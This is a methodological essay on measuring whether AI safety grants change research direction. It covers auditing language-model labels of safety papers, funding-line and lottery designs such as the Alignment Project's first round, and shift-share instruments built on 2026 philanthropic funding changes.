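| Use of the 1,000 human labels | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample of each group, without machine labels | ± 7.7 points |
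| Simple random sample of each group, with machine labels | ± 5.4 points |
| Extra marked papers, with machine labels | ± 4.2 points |

The gain is larger when safety is rarer. Suppose 2 per cent of papers in a group are about safety, and the machine has a hit rate of 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A simple random audit of 250 papers would include about 7 that the machine marked as safety, too few to show how often its marks are right. Under Carlson and Dell's rule for the most precise audit, a paper's chance of selection should be proportional to the typical size of the machine's error for papers of that kind. In this example, a marked paper should be about 11 times as likely to be selected as an unmarked one, so the 250 would include about 60 marked papers. The standard error of the safety share falls from 0.71 to 0.43 percentage points. A simple random audit would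 need nearly three times as many papers to match that precision.

But a team can include too many marked papers. If 225 of the 250 papers were marked, the standard error would rise to 1.1 points, because 25 unmarked papers give very little information about what the machine missed.

The true error sizes are unknown before the audit, so Carlson and Dell suggest substitutes such as the classifier's uncertainty. Another option is how close each text is in meaning to a phrase such as "this paper is about AI safety", measured with embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Reading more of the unmarked papers that score highly helps find missed ones, as long as the low-scoring papers keep some chance of selection.

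### Using an audit from another year

A team that has human labels only for 2023 but wants to estimate the safety share in 2026 has to assume that something about the labels stayed the same. Dell and Rambachan describe two such assumptions, which generally give different estimates from the same audit.

Under measurement stability, the hit rate s and the false-positive rate f stay the same. The team inverts the formula for the machine's share:

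p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Under outcome stability, a marked paper is as likely to be about safety as before, and so is an unmarked one:

p = c · m + q · (1 − m)

If the machine labelled the 2023 papers with the error rates used above, and 2 per cent of those papers were truly about safety, then about 63 per cent of the marked papers and 0.3 per cent of the unmarked ones were about safety. If the machine marks 5 per cent of papers in 2026, the estimated true share is 4.8 per cent under measurement stability and 3.5 per cent under outcome stability.

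Outcome stability is hard to defend if safety research is growing, because a mark is more likely to be right when there are more real safety papers. Measurement stability allows for growth, but it fails if authors change their vocabulary or the language model's developer updates the model. A study that relies on either assumption would miss relabelling that began after 2023, so a study of a recent policy needs a new audit.

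Inversion is also unreliable when safety papers are rare. If an audit finds that the machine wrongly marked 2 of 200 non-safety papers as safety, the estimated false-positive rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1 and 3.6 per cent. If the machine marks 2.7 per cent of all papers as safety, any false-positive rate above that implies a negative number of safety papers.

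When the audit covers every group and period, inverting each group's own error rates gives the same answer as adding the human-minus-machine gap, provided the team weights the audited papers when calculating those rates. In the first group of the worked example, the raw audit counts give a hit rate of 98 per cent and a false-positive rate of 12 per cent, because the audit contains so many marked papers. The weighted rates are 87 and 2 per cent.

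### When the label is an explanatory variable

Studies of path dependence also use machine-made labels as explanatory variables, for example to record whether a researcher has worked on safety before. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when labelling errors are small, ordinary confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre. In one simulation with 25,000 observations, 1.2 per cent of labels were wrong, yet the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true value only about 5 per cent of the time.

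Their correction adds back an estimate of the bias. For a regression with a constant and one yes-or-no label, it is:

corrected β = β · [1 + F / (m(1 − m))]

F is the number of false positives as a share of all observations, and m is the share of observations the machine marks. (Battaglia and colleagues call F the false-positive rate, but it is not the f used above, which is a share of papers that are not about safety.)

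Battaglia and colleagues applied the correction to 1.27 million American job advertisements from January 2022, which a language model had labelled as offering remote work or not. The classifier was very accurate, with 39 false positives and 34 false negatives in a test on 4,050 texts. They then regressed wages on the remote-work label separately for each occupation. The correction raised the average absolute coefficient by about half, from 0.226 to 0.337. Only 17.3 per cent of the uncorrected coefficients lay inside the corrected intervals.

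The correction is less suitable for labels of safety research. Its assumptions imply that errors are few and that misses roughly balance false positives, as they did in the test of the remote-work classifier. With 10 false positives and 3 misses per 1,000 researchers, the uncorrected estimate of a true gap of one paper a year is 0.63, and the correction raises it only to 0.87. The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the part of the outcome that the regression doesn't explain. In Farahat's remote-work study, the remote jobs that the model missed paid more than those it caught, which violates this assumption. If the team has a random audit of the same researchers, it can instead use Carlson and Dell's version of the human-minus-machine correction for explanatory variables, which makes neither assumption.

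Battaglia and colleagues also propose estimating the labels and the regression together, with a joint likelihood. For a label that is either safety (k = 1) or not (k = 0), one observation contributes:

L(i) = Σ P(k) · P(machine label of i | k) · P(outcome of i | k)

The sum runs over both values of k, so the model allows for errors in the machine's label. Battaglia and colleagues used this approach for measures that summarise many pieces of data, including an index of how 916 chief executives spent their time. With full diaries, the joint method and the usual two-step method both gave a coefficient of about 0.40 for the link between the index and company sales. With only a tenth of each diary, the two-step estimate fell to 0.21 and its interval included zero, while the joint estimate was 0.44. A lab with three or four papers a year poses a similar problem to a short diary, because a few papers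 are a noisy guide to its priorities. Unlike the audit-based correction, however, the joint method needs a correct model of how labels and outcomes arise.

The stock of a lab's past safety papers needs a correction in two steps. Carlson and Dell first use the audit to remove systematic errors from such totals, which leaves only random error with a known variance v. They then subtract that variance in the regression:

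β = Cov(K, y) / [Var(K) − v]

K is the corrected stock and y is the lab's current output. In the earlier example, where random errors made a coefficient of 0.3 appear as 0.2, the correction brings the estimate back to 0.3.

### When the human labels are wrong

None of these methods can correct a machine's unknown errors using human labels whose errors are also unknown. When few papers are about safety, the percentage of papers on which labellers agree is a poor check on their labels. Suppose two people each label 1,000 papers and each finds 20 on safety, but only 10 papers are labelled safety by both. They gave the same label to 98 per cent of papers, yet each confirmed only half of the other's safety papers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

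Dell and Rambachan treat disagreement among labellers as a sign that the definition or instructions need more work. If labellers disagree about RLHF papers, for instance, the team should write a rule for RLHF and relabel those papers. It should also publish how often labellers disagreed in each group and how it settled the disagreements.

Some human errors matter little in a difference-in-differences study. If labellers wrongly accept 1 per cent of non-safety papers in every group, the safety share rises by nearly a percentage point in all four groups and the estimated effect hardly changes. Errors that vary with the treatment are much more harmful. Researchers at funded labs may describe ordinary work in safety terms that lead both human labellers and the machine to mislabel it, even when the lab's name is hidden. The team could have a second set of labellers judge some of the papers from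 their methods and results alone. If that lowers the safety share mainly at funded labs after the grants, the first labellers probably repeated some of the machine's errors.

An old statistical result shows that three labellers' error rates can be estimated without knowing the true labels, provided each labeller does better than chance and their errors are independent. Language models used in place of people may not meet the second condition. Dell and Rambachan point to evidence that leading models tend to make mistakes on the same items, and that more capable models do so more. If three models all mistake the same RLHF papers for safety research, their agreement will make the labels look more reliable than they are.

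Vocabulary will keep changing after the audit, so a team that updates its study every year needs people to label a new sample of papers each year, though it can keep the old human labels. If a company withdraws the language model, the team can relabel all the papers with another model and check the results against the existing human labels. The sampling weights stay valid because they record how the team chose the papers for human labeling.

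### One definition or several

An audit measures how well a machine follows a rule, so it can't settle a dispute over the rule itself, such as whether work on fairness counts as safety research.

A dispute over definitions is different from disagreement between prompts. Ludwig and colleagues labelled financial headlines with five language models and nine prompts, and the estimated link between good or bad news and share returns varied in size and even in sign. Dell and Rambachan cite a re-analysis of 21 published studies in which a handful of paraphrased prompts could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant. If every prompt is meant to apply the same rule, an audit removes most of the freedom to choose a result by choosing a prompt, because the corrected estimates are all of the same quantity and should differ only by chance. Corrected estimates under different definitions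 can differ however large the audit is, because they measure different quantities.

Choosing a single definition of safety in advance gives a funder a clear answer and prevents the team from picking the most favourable result. It suits a funder with a specific aim, such as more research on detecting deception in models, but a reader who defines safety differently learns little from the estimate. Reporting results for several definitions serves more readers but makes a false positive more likely. With five unrelated tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 23 per cent. The definitions overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a team could still emphasise whichever result looked best.

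A reasonable compromise is to name one main definition before seeing the results and report a few others beside it, each with its own correction and interval. Labellers can record specific features of each paper, such as whether it studies RLHF, fairness or robustness and whether it aims to reduce harm, instead of a single yes or no. The team can then use one audit for any definition built from those features. It should not average the results across definitions, because the average of a 30 per cent rise under a narrow definition and no change under a broad one would describe neither kind of research.

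## Comparing winners and losers of safety grants: cut-offs and lotteries

With corrected labels, a research team can measure how much safety work grant winners went on to do, but it still has to estimate what they would have done without the money. Rejected applicants can help with this estimate because they also wanted to do safety research and applied in the same round. But reviewers try to pick the better proposals, so the winners might have published more even without the grant. A regression discontinuity design reduces this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line. A lottery removes it by choosing winners at random from the proposals that reviewers consider good enough.

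### The jump at the funding line

Suppose a funder pays for every proposal that scores at least 7 out of 10. A proposal with 7.1 is probably not much better than one with 6.9, and the choice of reviewers may have decided which one was funded. *A year in metascience (2025)*, by the UK government's Metascience Unit, describes a trial in which agreement between reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal and 0.7 with nine. On the usual interpretation of this measure, more than half of the variation in three-reviewer averages comes from the reviewers rather than the proposals.

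In the sharp version of the design, everyone above the line wins and everyone below it loses. The team keeps only applicants close to the line and estimates:

Y(i) = α + τ · D(i) + β1 · [X(i) − c] + β2 · D(i) · [X(i) − c] + ε(i)

Y(i) is the outcome for applicant i, such as the number of safety papers in the three years after the decision. X(i) is the score, c is the cut-off, and D(i) is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. Applicants with better scores may publish more with or without a grant, so the two β terms allow a separate straight line on each side of the cut-off. The effect of the grant, τ, is the vertical gap between the two lines at the cut-off. A narrow window around the cut-off makes winners and losers more alike but leaves fewer applicants to compare, so the team should report results for several widths.

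Funders often make exceptions. The fuzzy version allows for them by dividing one jump by another:

effect of the grant = jump in the outcome at the cut-off / jump in the share funded at the cut-off

If applicants just above the cut-off average 2.0 safety papers and those just below average 1.4, the difference is 0.6 papers. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second got the grant, the share funded also differs by 0.6. Dividing the first difference by the second gives an estimated effect of one paper per grant for applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cut-off they fell. This estimate is valid only if crossing the cut-off affects later research through the grant alone. Dividing also magnifies noise. If the share funded differs by only 10 percentage points, the standard error of the estimate is about ten times that of the difference in papers.

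### Checking for manipulated scores

Applicants rarely know the cut-off in advance, but panel members may. If the cut-off is 7 and they raise a favourite's score from 6.9 to 7.1, the applicants just above the cut-off are no longer comparable with those just below it.

One check is to count the applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Suppose 40 applicants scored within half a point of it, 28 above and 12 below. If both sides were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. The team should also compare what the two groups had done before they applied, because a jump in earlier safety papers at the cut-off can't be an effect of the grant. A third check is to repeat the analysis at scores where funding doesn't change, such as 6 or 8, and see whether similar jumps appear there.

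Whole-number scores make these checks difficult because dozens of applicants may share the cut-off score. Scores recorded before the panel met help because they are usually finer, and the panel could not yet have adjusted them to move an applicant above the cut-off.

Britain's move to distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, may create a new opening for manipulation, because applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals. It also gives each proposal more reviews, which makes scores finer. The UK Metascience Unit found that it shortened decision times by about three months. According to the Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*, the government will introduce it at every British research council.

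### Small effects when losers find other money

The best-known study of this kind examines grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of biomedical research. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared researchers whose applications from 1980 to 2000 fell on either side of the funding cut-off, adjusting for grants awarded out of score order. A standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

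Jacob and Lefgren attribute this apparently poor return to losers finding other money. A researcher who comes close to winning an NIH grant can often get one from another agency or a foundation, or win at the next attempt, so the study compares people with an NIH grant to people who mostly have some other grant. In earlier work, they found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one extra publication, but this was a 20 per cent increase for these younger researchers.

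Small companies may have fewer alternatives to grants. Sabrina Howell (2017) studied applicants to a US Department of Energy grant programme and found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital.

AI safety applicants who lose one grant can also seek support elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered funding, office space and computing power, with a deadline at the end of October 2026. Suppose a grant raises the chance that an applicant is still doing safety research three years later by 28 percentage points, and 30 per cent of losers get an equally useful grant elsewhere. The difference between winners and losers in the share still doing safety research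 would then be only about 20 points.

A trustee deciding whether to keep this fund open would want the 20-point figure, which measures what the fund added given that others exist. A government interested in what safety money achieves in general would want the 28-point figure. The team can recover it by dividing 20 by 0.7, the difference between the share of winners and the share of losers that got funding from any source. To calculate that difference, the team needs to know which losers got funding elsewhere.

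### When programme staff overrule the scores

Whether a cut-off exists has to be checked in the data. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) examined the NIH postdoctoral fellowships in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*. Outside reviewers score each proposal, staff weigh the best-scoring ones against their institute's priorities, and the institute's director or a delegate decides. From 1996 to 2008, 12.3 per cent of applicants got a decision that did not follow the order of scores, and the share ranged from about 7 to 21 per cent in individual rounds. Heggeness and colleagues conclude that neither the sharp nor the fuzzy version of the cut-off design is valid for these fellowships. They also object that earlier work drew one cut-off per institute and year, although the institutes decided in separate rounds.

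A fuzzy design can still work with an exception rate of 12.3 per cent if the funder set the cut-off without regard to particular applicants and the chance of funding clearly jumps there. It is harder to use when staff choose the cut-off and the exceptions together, because the team then has to infer the cut-off from the list of winners, and that cut-off depends on which applicants the staff liked.

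Heggeness and colleagues instead matched winners with losers who had similar scores and backgrounds. Among the 14,276 applicants they analysed, 20.4 per cent of winners and 12.2 per cent of losers later won one of the NIH's main grants for independent researchers. Matching reduced this gap from 8.2 percentage points to between 2.6 and 4.6. Much of the raw gap therefore came from differences between winners and losers that existed before the fellowship was awarded.

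Matching assumes that staff did not act on information missing from the data. This is hard to reconcile with interviews in the same study, in which staff described reading the whole application and defending the proposals that best fitted their priorities. The assumption would be even less plausible for safety grants, because staff who prefer applicants with a real commitment to safety are selecting for the outcome the team wants to measure, and the scores may not record that commitment.

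A cut-off in reviewers' scores is useless for measuring the effect of a grant if the scores barely affect who wins. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,488 applications to a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan, in which anonymous experts scored proposals and panels of local science managers chose the winners. The scores explained little of who won, and the most important factor was how close an applicant's organisation was to the decision-makers.

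### Lotteries among fundable proposals

In a partial lottery, also known as partial randomisation, reviewers first reject the proposals they consider too weak, and some funders also accept the very best outright. The funder then draws winners at random from the rest. At the time of the draw, winners and losers differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody recorded, such as ambition or commitment to safety. Evaluators therefore don't need to assume anything about how scores relate to later research, and they can compare all the proposals in the draw instead of only those that scored close to a cut-off.

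The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its small research grants since 2022. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that about 60 per cent of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. The pool of applicants has grown by about 70 per cent, and the latest round it covers received over 1,100 applications, up from about 600 before the trial.

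Some of that growth might have happened anyway, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...?*, used two of the Academy's other schemes as a comparison. They attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. Applicant numbers rose in every group they examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. So although a draw gives a fair comparison among the people who enter it, they may differ from those who would have applied to an ordinary competition.

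The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) uses chance more sparingly. Since 2023, one of its schemes has been able to fund the top band of proposals outright and draw lots among those in the band below. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’*, an analysis by the council's parent body, compared about 605 applications under the new scheme with a similar number under the schemes it replaced. The success rate of white applicants was about 16 percentage points higher than that of other applicants under the old schemes, and about 9 points higher under the new one. But the draw happened to favour applicants from other ethnic groups, and a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points. The change from the old schemes was not statistically significant. Even a draw among all fundable proposals could have done little to narrow the gap, because much of it arose when reviewers decided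 which proposals were fundable.

The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and judged the evidence insufficient to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool of funding policy. That judgement concerns whether lotteries make funding fairer or cheaper, so a safety funder could accept it and still hold a lottery to find out what its grants do. Results so far from the two British trials cover who applied and who won, but not what winners and losers went on to publish. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because its grants run for up to two years and three years was too short to see the results.

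### The Alignment Project's first round

The most informative test case in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. A British government body runs it, and its backers include other governments, charities and AI companies. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round, which opened in July 2025, received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Of these, 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. The grants total £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

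The 41 shortlisted losers look like a natural comparison group. For a yes/no outcome, such as whether an applicant is still publishing safety research three years later, the smallest difference the team can reliably detect is:

d = 2.8 · √[ p(1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose there are 60 winners and 41 losers, and p, the proportion expected to still be in safety research without a grant, is 50 per cent. Then d is 2.8 × 0.5 × 0.203, or about 28 percentage points. If half of the losers stay in safety research, at least 78 per cent of the winners would have to stay for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) recommends a 90 per cent chance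 of detection where possible, which raises d to about 33 points.

The 28-point figure is too low if scores decided who won, because the formula assumes that a lottery separated the 60 winners from the 41 losers. In that case, the team has to adjust for the score, which reduces precision because winners have high scores almost by definition. The adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and winning. For scores on a bell curve with 60 winners out of 101, r² is about 0.624, so the variance is 2.7 times as large and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 46 points. Practically every winner would have to stay in safety research for the team to detect a difference.

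The selection process also makes winners and losers harder to compare. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant spends four weeks improving the proposal with an expert, called a research sponsor. A panel that excludes the sponsors then assesses the proposal, and each funder in the coalition may also score it by its own criteria. Shortlisted applicants who lose have therefore had a month of expert help with a safety project. If that help alone persuades some of them to carry on, the comparison measures the added effect of the money but not the effect of the help. And because several funders may apply their own criteria, there may be no single cut-off around which to compare applicants.

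The team could instead compare applicants at the earlier stage, matching the 101 who were shortlisted against the 101 who came closest to being shortlisted. If we ignore the adjustment for scores, this comparison could detect a 20-point effect of being shortlisted. Because 59 per cent of shortlisted applicants won a grant, that corresponds to a 33-point effect of the grant, provided the advice had no effect of its own.

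More rounds would help, since two rounds of this size would bring 28 points down to 20. According to the announcement of the 60 grants, applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. But according to the current version of the programme's website, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grants.

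### Records that funders would have to keep

No later study can recover a score that a funder has deleted, and losing applications are the easiest to delete. An evaluation needs these records for everyone who applied:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer's score, before any discussion | Shows where applicants stood before the panel could adjust anything |
| The score after discussion, with the reason for each change | Reveals favours near the line |
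| The cut-off in each round, and when the funder set it | Shows whether the line came before the choice of winners |
| Each coalition member's own scores and decisions | Separates several cut-offs that a single list of winners would blur |
| Hours of advice each applicant received | Allows for help given to losers |
| Other grants sought and won, from a short yearly survey | Corrects for losers who found money elsewhere |
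| Researcher identifiers and earlier papers | Links applicants to their work before and after |

The Alignment Project already collects most of the data in the last row. In its first-stage form, applicants provide a link to a professional profile, the names of key collaborators and up to five relevant outputs. They also agree that the institute and its partners may process the data in the form. A funder that plans an evaluation should tell applicants so explicitly and say how long it will keep rejected applicants' records.

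### A lottery that a safety funder could run

Suppose a funder has money for 100 grants and receives 800 applications. Reviewers pick the best 20, which win outright, and judge another 220 good enough to fund. The funder draws 80 of these at random and rejects the other 140. It gives advice either to all 220 before the draw or only to the winners afterwards, in which case the advice counts as part of the grant. It can hold separate draws for people who have worked on safety before and people who have not, to keep the groups balanced. Each person may enter only once, so that nobody appears on both a winning and a losing proposal.

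The comparison is between the 80 winners and the 140 losers. A winner who turns down the grant still counts as a winner, because the people who turn down grants may be unusual.

Stafford and colleagues list what the team must settle in advance: the population, the treatments to compare, the outcome, how to summarise the difference, and how to handle events such as a career change or a grant from another source. They ask whether a lottery works better than a committee, but the same list applies to a trial of the grants themselves, and the outcome is the hardest item to settle.

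For a safety funder, the outcome should be each applicant's later research direction. Labellers who don't know who won mark every paper by each named applicant as safety, capabilities or grey, whether or not it belongs to the proposed project, and the team counts each type. Papers from the grant period are a poor measure by themselves, because a winner who delivers the funded safety project will have a safety paper even if the grant changed nothing else. Papers from work begun after the money has run out are better evidence of a lasting change of direction.

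The team also needs a rule for career moves. If an AI company hired a winner to do unpublished safety work, that person would seem to have left the field. The team can record employers and job descriptions as a second outcome, and report how the result changes if it counts such people as still in safety research.

The number of grants limits precision more than the number of applicants does. For a yes/no outcome with a 50 per cent baseline:

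| Winners in the draw | Losers in the draw | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 28 points |
| 60 | 420 | 19 points |
| 80 | 140 | 20 points |
| 120 | 240 | 16 points |
| 240 | 480 | 11 points |

With 60 winners, the figure can't fall below 18 points, however many losers there are. To get more winners, a funder could split £27 million into 120 grants of £225,000 instead of 60 of £450,000, but each grant might then be too small to change anyone's direction. Using information from before the draw also lowers the figure. If applicants' earlier papers explain half of the variation in the outcome, it falls from 20 points in the example above to 14. Several funders could also run draws under the same rules and pool the results, which would be easier for a coalition that already shares applications.

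### Objections and replies

A draw lowers the average quality of the funded projects, so some people will object that safety research is too important to leave to chance. It does not reduce the number of grants, and reviewers still decide on the strongest and weakest proposals. In the example, reviewers would otherwise have funded the 80 best-scoring proposals out of the 220. If scores follow a bell curve and agree with true quality only as well as the 0.4 for three reviewers implies, choosing at random lowers the average quality of those 80 projects by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the distance between the 82nd and the 75th percentile of all applications. A funder that spends tens of millions of pounds without knowing whether its grants change anything may find this loss acceptable. The loss would be larger for a funder with nine careful reviewers per proposal.

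A funder can use a lottery and still favour better proposals by giving them better odds. Suppose proposals in the upper half of the pool have a 50 per cent chance of winning and those in the lower half have a 20 per cent chance. The team then compares winners and losers within each half and combines the two results. The estimate is somewhat less precise than with equal odds, but the comparison is still fair because chance decides who wins within each half.

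Losers may also resent being part of an experiment, but they would risk rejection in any oversubscribed competition, and tracking their public papers requires nothing from them. To be fair to applicants, the funder should announce the lottery in the call for proposals. Strong applicants who dislike lotteries may then apply elsewhere, while weaker ones see a better chance. Stafford and colleagues say a trial should measure lower application quality, damage to the funder's reputation and stigma for the winners as possible harms. The funder could limit the stigma by not publishing which applicants won outright, since outsiders could not then tell who won by lottery.

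An extra 500 applications a year, as at the British Academy, would give a study a larger sample but reviewers more work. Limits on applications per person or per university would keep the number down.

A funder could also ask applicants whether they need the money. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, does something close to this. AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks for proposals for research that would not otherwise occur. Applicants have an obvious reason to say this about their research, and many may believe it. If the funder chose winners by lottery, it could then check how many losers did the research anyway.

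The slowness of the method is harder to answer. If grants last two years and the team waits another two for papers, the first solid result arrives after four years, when the field may have changed greatly. Preprints and job changes give earlier signs. The results also apply only to middle-ranked proposals. They do not show what the best 20 grants achieved, or what happened to the field as a whole if winners hired researchers away from losers. But a funder deciding whether to make 150 grants next year instead of 100 would spend the extra money on those middle-ranked proposals.

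## Using changes in funding and computing power that researchers did not choose

A grant lottery can measure how winning a grant affects applicants, but not how doubling a field's budget affects the whole field. A bigger budget may draw in people who would not otherwise have applied, push up salaries or lead other donors to pull back. To measure these effects, researchers have to compare labs or topics whose funding changed by different amounts, for reasons unrelated to how promising their research was.

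A change in funding or computing power that researchers did not choose can serve as an instrument. Suppose a funder changes its accounting rules, and the labs that happen to benefit end up with 5 per cent more safety funding and 2 per cent more safety papers than other labs. The estimated elasticity is then 2 / 5 = 0.4. This estimate would be too high if the new rules also freed the same labs from writing progress reports, because the time saved would account for part of the 2 per cent.

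### Windfalls in American medical research

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses an instrument of this kind, based on the funding rules of the NIH, the American funder of biomedical research. It tests whether NIH money leads drug and biotechnology firms to patent more.

About 180 NIH committees, each specialising in one area of science, score grant applications. The money belongs to 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. Each institute orders its applications by their rank within the committee that scored them, and funds them in that order until its budget runs out. Whether a cancer proposal on cell signalling is funded therefore depends partly on how cancer proposals ranked in other committees.

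The economists followed combinations of disease, area of science and year, such as cancer and cell signalling in 1995. For each, they took the applications within 25 places of the institute's cut-off and assumed that every one had an even chance of winning. In their illustration, five $2 million proposals on tumour physiology lie near the cancer institute's cut-off, so the area's expected funding is $5 million. If three proposals win, the area gets $6 million, a windfall of $1 million.

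These windfalls are the instrument. Across 14,085 combinations from 1980 to 2005, each extra dollar of windfall was associated with about $1.10 more total funding. Windfalls from the year before or the year after did not predict funding, as expected if the windfalls were due to luck.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more private patents, an elasticity of 0.44. The count includes all private patents in related areas, whether or not they cite NIH-funded work, so it accounts for research that firms dropped because the government was already funding it. The standard error is 1.37, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 5.4. An ordinary regression with the same controls gave 3.6 patents, with a standard error of 0.8. At least half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. An AI study that looked for results only in the funded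 topic could miss a similar share of the effect.

Windfall studies miss researchers who move into a field because they expect money there. Windfalls arrive after people have applied, so they can't attract anyone to a topic, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate covers only unexpected money. This omission matters for measuring the direction of research because a funder who announces a large safety programme hopes to draw researchers into the field.

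The design also needs many close decisions. Suppose a safety funder sorts proposals into eight topics, and each topic has five £450,000 proposals near the cut-off. A typical windfall would be about £500,000 per topic (£450,000 × √5 / 2). That is a useful amount of variation, but one funding round gives only eight observations. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), finds most of its grants through its own research instead of open competitions, so most of its decisions have no cut-off.

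### Weighting a funding change by each lab's earlier topics

Where no cut-off exists, a team can combine changes in funding across the whole field with each lab's earlier exposure to them. Economists call the result a shift-share instrument, and the fuel price in the car study has the same form:

z(i,t) = Σ s(i,k) · g(k,t)

Here s(i,k) is the share of lab i's earlier papers on topic k, and g(k,t) is the growth in funding for that topic across the field. The lab in the earlier example, with 30 per cent of its papers on interpretability and 10 per cent on robustness, had an exposure of 17 per cent. A lab with 5 per cent on interpretability and 35 per cent on robustness would have had an exposure of 9.5 per cent. The team then checks whether the first lab's funding and safety output grew faster than the second's.

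Both labs did 40 per cent of their earlier work on safety, so comparing them is fair. A lab with only 4 per cent would have a very low exposure whichever safety topics it preferred, and its research may follow a different trend from that of labs that specialise in safety. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) recommends controlling for the sum of each unit's shares, separately in each period, to remove this difference.

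In AI safety, controlling for a lab's earlier safety share can remove all the variation in exposure. If one dominant funder raises its spending on every safety topic by 30 per cent, each lab's exposure is 30 per cent of its earlier safety share, so labs with the same share have the same exposure. The instrument works only to the extent that some safety topics gain much more than others.

### Two ways to justify the instrument

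A team can defend a shift-share instrument by arguing that the exposure shares are unrelated to later trends, which is the parallel-trends assumption applied to each topic separately. Borusyak and colleagues consider this plausible when the shares are tailored to the cause under study, but not when the shares also measure exposure to many other changes.

A lab's mix of topics also determines how much it is affected by many changes other than funding. Interpretability labs gain from more grants, but also from the release of models whose inner workings outsiders can inspect, from better software and from companies' demand for people with interpretability skills. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) describes the same problem in two well-known studies of American workers, one on the effect of Chinese imports and the other on the effect of industrial robots. Both used regions'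 earlier mix of industries as the exposure, but that mix could not have affected jobs only through imports if it also affected them through robots.

The share of a lab's budget that came from one funder is a more specific measure of the lab's exposure to changes in that funder's budget. But funders don't choose labs at random, so a team that uses this measure should at least check whether the labs that relied most on the funder were growing faster before the funder's budget changed.

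Alternatively, the team can argue that the funding changes themselves are as good as random. The labs' topic mixes may then be related to anything at all, because a weighted average of random changes is itself random. This argument needs many independent changes. With only three, the topic that gained most could easily be one whose labs were about to grow anyway. Borusyak and colleagues suggest reporting the effective number of changes:

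effective number = 1 / Σ s(k)²

where s(k) is the average lab's exposure to change k. Twenty equally important changes give 20, while one change with a weight of 80 per cent and ten with 2 per cent each give about 1.6.

### The funding surge of 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI safety appears to have tripled in a year. The figures below are rough estimates, in millions of dollars, from public grant records and announcements. They include some money twice because large funders also give through smaller ones.

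| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Smaller funders | about 65 | about 80 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 to 56 per cent, but it still accounts for about half of the increase. If labs depend on each funder in proportion to what it spends, the effective number of independent changes is about 1.8 using the 2025 figures and 2.6 using the 2026 figures. Splitting the money into 30 research topics would not add many independent changes, because the same few people decide how much most of those topics get. With so few independent changes, standard errors are unreliable however many labs are in the panel.

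The changes are also hard to defend as random, because alarm about AI or a promising new line of research can increase both grants and safety work. Only the part of the surge that has another cause, such as a change in a donor's wealth, is useful.

Share prices are one possible source of such changes because they affect how much some donors can give. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. But OpenAI's value rises when its models improve, and better models also give safety researchers more to study and employers more reason to hire them. The foundation's wealth is therefore linked to safety research in ways other than through its grants. The same problem applies, less severely, to the value of a technology company that spends heavily on AI. A team could remove the part of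 a donor's wealth that moves with AI shares in general and use only the rest, but a few donors would still provide only a few observations.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a better candidate. It ended the FTX Future Fund, which had supported AI safety among other causes, for reasons unrelated to AI research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the two events. A team could instead compare groups that had relied on FTX money with similar groups that had other donors. However, the fund had been making grants for less than a year, so there is little data to show whether the two sets of groups were following similar trends before the collapse.

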